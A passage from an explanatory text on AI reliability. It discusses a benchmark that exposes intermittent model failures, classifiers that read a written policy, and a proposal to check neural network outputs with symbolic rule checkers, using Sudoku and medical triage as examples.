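An average over single tries can also hide intermittent failures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built to expose them. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. Each family started from a question that at least one of five leading models had answered wrongly at least once in four tries.

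The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required success every time across repeated tries and variants, the five models' average fell to 85.8%, and the best model scored 92.4%. All five scored 100% when they only had to succeed once per family of variants.

Two hypothetical models illustrate this pattern. Model A has a 3% chance of failing any question, while Model B always fails the same three questions out of 100 and never fails the others.

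| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on a single try | 97% | 97% |
| Correct at least once in four tries | almost 100% | 97% |
| Correct on all four tries | 88.5% | 97% |

The leading models look more like model A. If each try independently had a 97% chance of success, all four would succeed 0.97⁴ = 88.5% of the time, so scattered failures would roughly account for a fall to about 86%. But the tries cover different variants, so a model that always failed one variant in a family could produce the same pattern.

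The difference affects the remedy. A developer could ask model A the same question four times and flag the case if any answer calls for it. The chance of missing a case that should be flagged would fall from 3% to less than one in a million, though false alarms would increase. Model B would still miss the same three cases. Categorical errors in ordinary classifiers are like model B's, because a fixed model gives the same case the same score every time. The error on the asthma vignette without measurements also appears to be of this kind, since ChatGPT Health rated the case less urgent than it was in 15 of 16 responses.

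The error rates apply to questions chosen partly because models fail them, so they overstate how often the same models fail easy questions in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less there than on text and symbols.

### Classifiers that read a written policy

Most classifiers learn from labeled examples without being given the rule in words. With a policy-reading classifier, the user supplies a written policy along with each case, and a language model returns a verdict and its reasons. In October 2025, OpenAI released one called gpt-oss-safeguard, meant mainly for moderating online content, in two sizes with downloadable weights. A gardening forum could give it a policy that bans selling pesticides but allows discussing them, and later change the policy by editing a sentence.

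This approach is most useful for rare conditions. The penalised classifier in the poison example needed several deaths in its training data before it would flag anyone. A classifier that reads a written policy can follow the sentence "flag anyone with a lethal dose in the blood" without any example cases, and can apply it to records that express the same fact in different words.

Labeled examples still have advantages. When OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, it said that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform it on complex risks. A large set of examples can convey distinctions that nobody has managed to write down. A trained classifier also gives a score rather than a plain yes or no, so its owner can adjust the threshold until the false-alarm rate is acceptable.

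A reasoning model is too slow and expensive to run on every post on a large platform, so OpenAI suggests using a small, fast classifier to choose which posts the reasoning model should examine. If the classifier wrongly clears a post, the reasoning model never checks it against the policy, however well the policy covers it.

A policy in the prompt makes a violation less likely but can't exclude one. Fraile Navarro and colleagues told the models to separate how serious a condition might be from how urgently the patient needs care. With that instruction, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 90.0% on the rewritten vignettes, the highest result in the paper. Its best score without the instruction was 86.7%, a difference of about two vignettes out of 60 in a single run.

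The user therefore has to measure the violation rate, as with any other classifier, and measure it again after changing the policy or the model, because either change can alter any verdict.

### The case for a symbolic check

In *Position*, Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026) argue that a program should check the output whenever someone can write down the hard constraints, checking an answer takes little computation compared with finding one, and violations have serious consequences. Their main example is Sudoku. Finding a solution can take a long search, but a program can check a finished grid in less than a microsecond.

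Several neural networks have learned Sudoku from solved puzzles. SATNet solved 98.3% of test puzzles with 31 to 42 clues, the range it had trained on, but only 3.2% of puzzles with 17 to 34 clues. AKOrN, the best purely neural solver in the paper, solved 89.5% of the harder set, even when it made 4,096 attempts per puzzle and took a vote among them. If a puzzle has one solution, any other completed grid that keeps the clues must break a rule, so AKOrN broke a rule on the other 10.5%.

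The rules of Sudoku are the same for both sets of puzzles, so SATNet had learned something that worked for puzzles like its training data, not the rules in a form it could apply to all puzzles. But puzzles with fewer clues also require more searching, so the drop reflects both breaking rules and failing to find the solution.

Kong and colleagues contrast these networks with NeurASP, in which a neural network only reads the digits from an image and a conventional solver fills in the grid. NeurASP broke no rules and needed 25 training examples, compared with 216,000 for a network that had to learn the puzzle itself. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that the two networks had different tasks, but argue that making the task easier is exactly the benefit. If NeurASP misreads a digit, though, its solution follows the rules but solves a different puzzle from the one in the image.

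In the proposed design, a network suggests an answer, and a checker either accepts it or reports which rule it broke, for example that two cells in row 3 both contain a 5. The network uses the report to try again. After a fixed number of failures, a conventional solver takes over. Every answer the system returns has either passed the checker or come from the solver, so the violation rate is zero however bad the network is.

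The network is unnecessary for Sudoku itself, because the solver takes about 42 microseconds on the hardest puzzles, while the network takes about 10 milliseconds per suggestion. The design makes more sense for problems that a conventional solver handles slowly, or whose input is an image or free text.

The evidence from other fields is mixed. On delivery routes with time windows, one neural method produced impossible routes 38% of the time, while another that repaired its routes in up to ten steps did so 0.03% of the time. On a programming benchmark, feedback from test runs raised GPT-4's success rate from 80% to 91%. But the model wrote those tests itself, and passing a few tests does not prove that a program is correct. For mathematical proofs, the paper compares one system that solved 53% of the problems with another that solved 95% by checking each step. Because these are different systems,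 the checking may account for only part of the difference.

### The evidence from newer models

Kong and colleagues say that a purely neural system would refute their position if it broke the rules in fewer than 1% of cases on a benchmark fixed in advance and unlike its training data. The system may not call a solver or checker, or have the rules built into its design.

Their main figure for language models is that GPT-5 solved 33% of the hardest set in Sudoku-Bench, a collection of unusual Sudoku puzzles. But GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and a model can fail to solve a puzzle without breaking a rule. Later models have become much better at strict formal tasks. Kelly and colleagues mention AI-assisted progress, formally verified by computer, on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Models can now help produce long arguments in which every step has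 to obey exact rules. In this work a program checks the steps, as Kong and colleagues recommend.

The best counter-evidence comes from the non-visual questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, which include following strict instructions and manipulating symbols by rule. These questions accounted for 27% of the wrong answers. The five best models were wrong 2% to 4% of the time, so if the same share holds for them, they made non-visual errors in only about 0.5% to 1% of all tries. Their error rate on non-visual questions alone would be higher, because those questions are only part of the total. It may still not be far above the 1% limit, even though the questions were chosen because models had failed similar ones.

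The retest of the medical vignettes suggests the same conclusion. With the original prompt, the six models chose the emergency room in all 36 runs of the three emergency vignettes other than the one describing asthma without measurements. Even if the runs were independent, 36 successes would show only that the violation rate is below about 8%.

A language model can also write a program that solves the puzzle and run it. Kong and colleagues count this as symbolic integration, so it can't refute their claim. They object to leaving the decision to the model, which may not call the solver, may describe the problem to it wrongly, or may ignore its answer. A mandatory check keeps the model from skipping the solver or ignoring its answer, but it doesn't prevent a wrong description, because a checker that receives the wrong problem will approve a wrong answer.

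Medical triage only partly meets the three conditions. Checking a blood value against a limit is easy and missing an emergency is dangerous, but doctors disagree about some of the rules. Even a rule they agree on can miss a case. The ketoacidosis patient had a blood pH of 7.31, bicarbonate of 18 and ketones of 2.8. The 2024 consensus statement, one of the guidelines that Ramaswamy and colleagues cite, requires ketones of at least 3.0 and either a pH below 7.3 or bicarbonate below 18. A program that applied those limits exactly would not have blocked the advice to wait.

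A floor rule with wider limits would have caught this patient but also caused more false alarms. An output rule could instead require the response to advise going to the emergency room whenever its explanation names ketoacidosis as the likely diagnosis. That rule needs no limits for blood values, but it depends on a program correctly recognising the diagnosis in the text, and it does nothing when the model fails to mention the danger.
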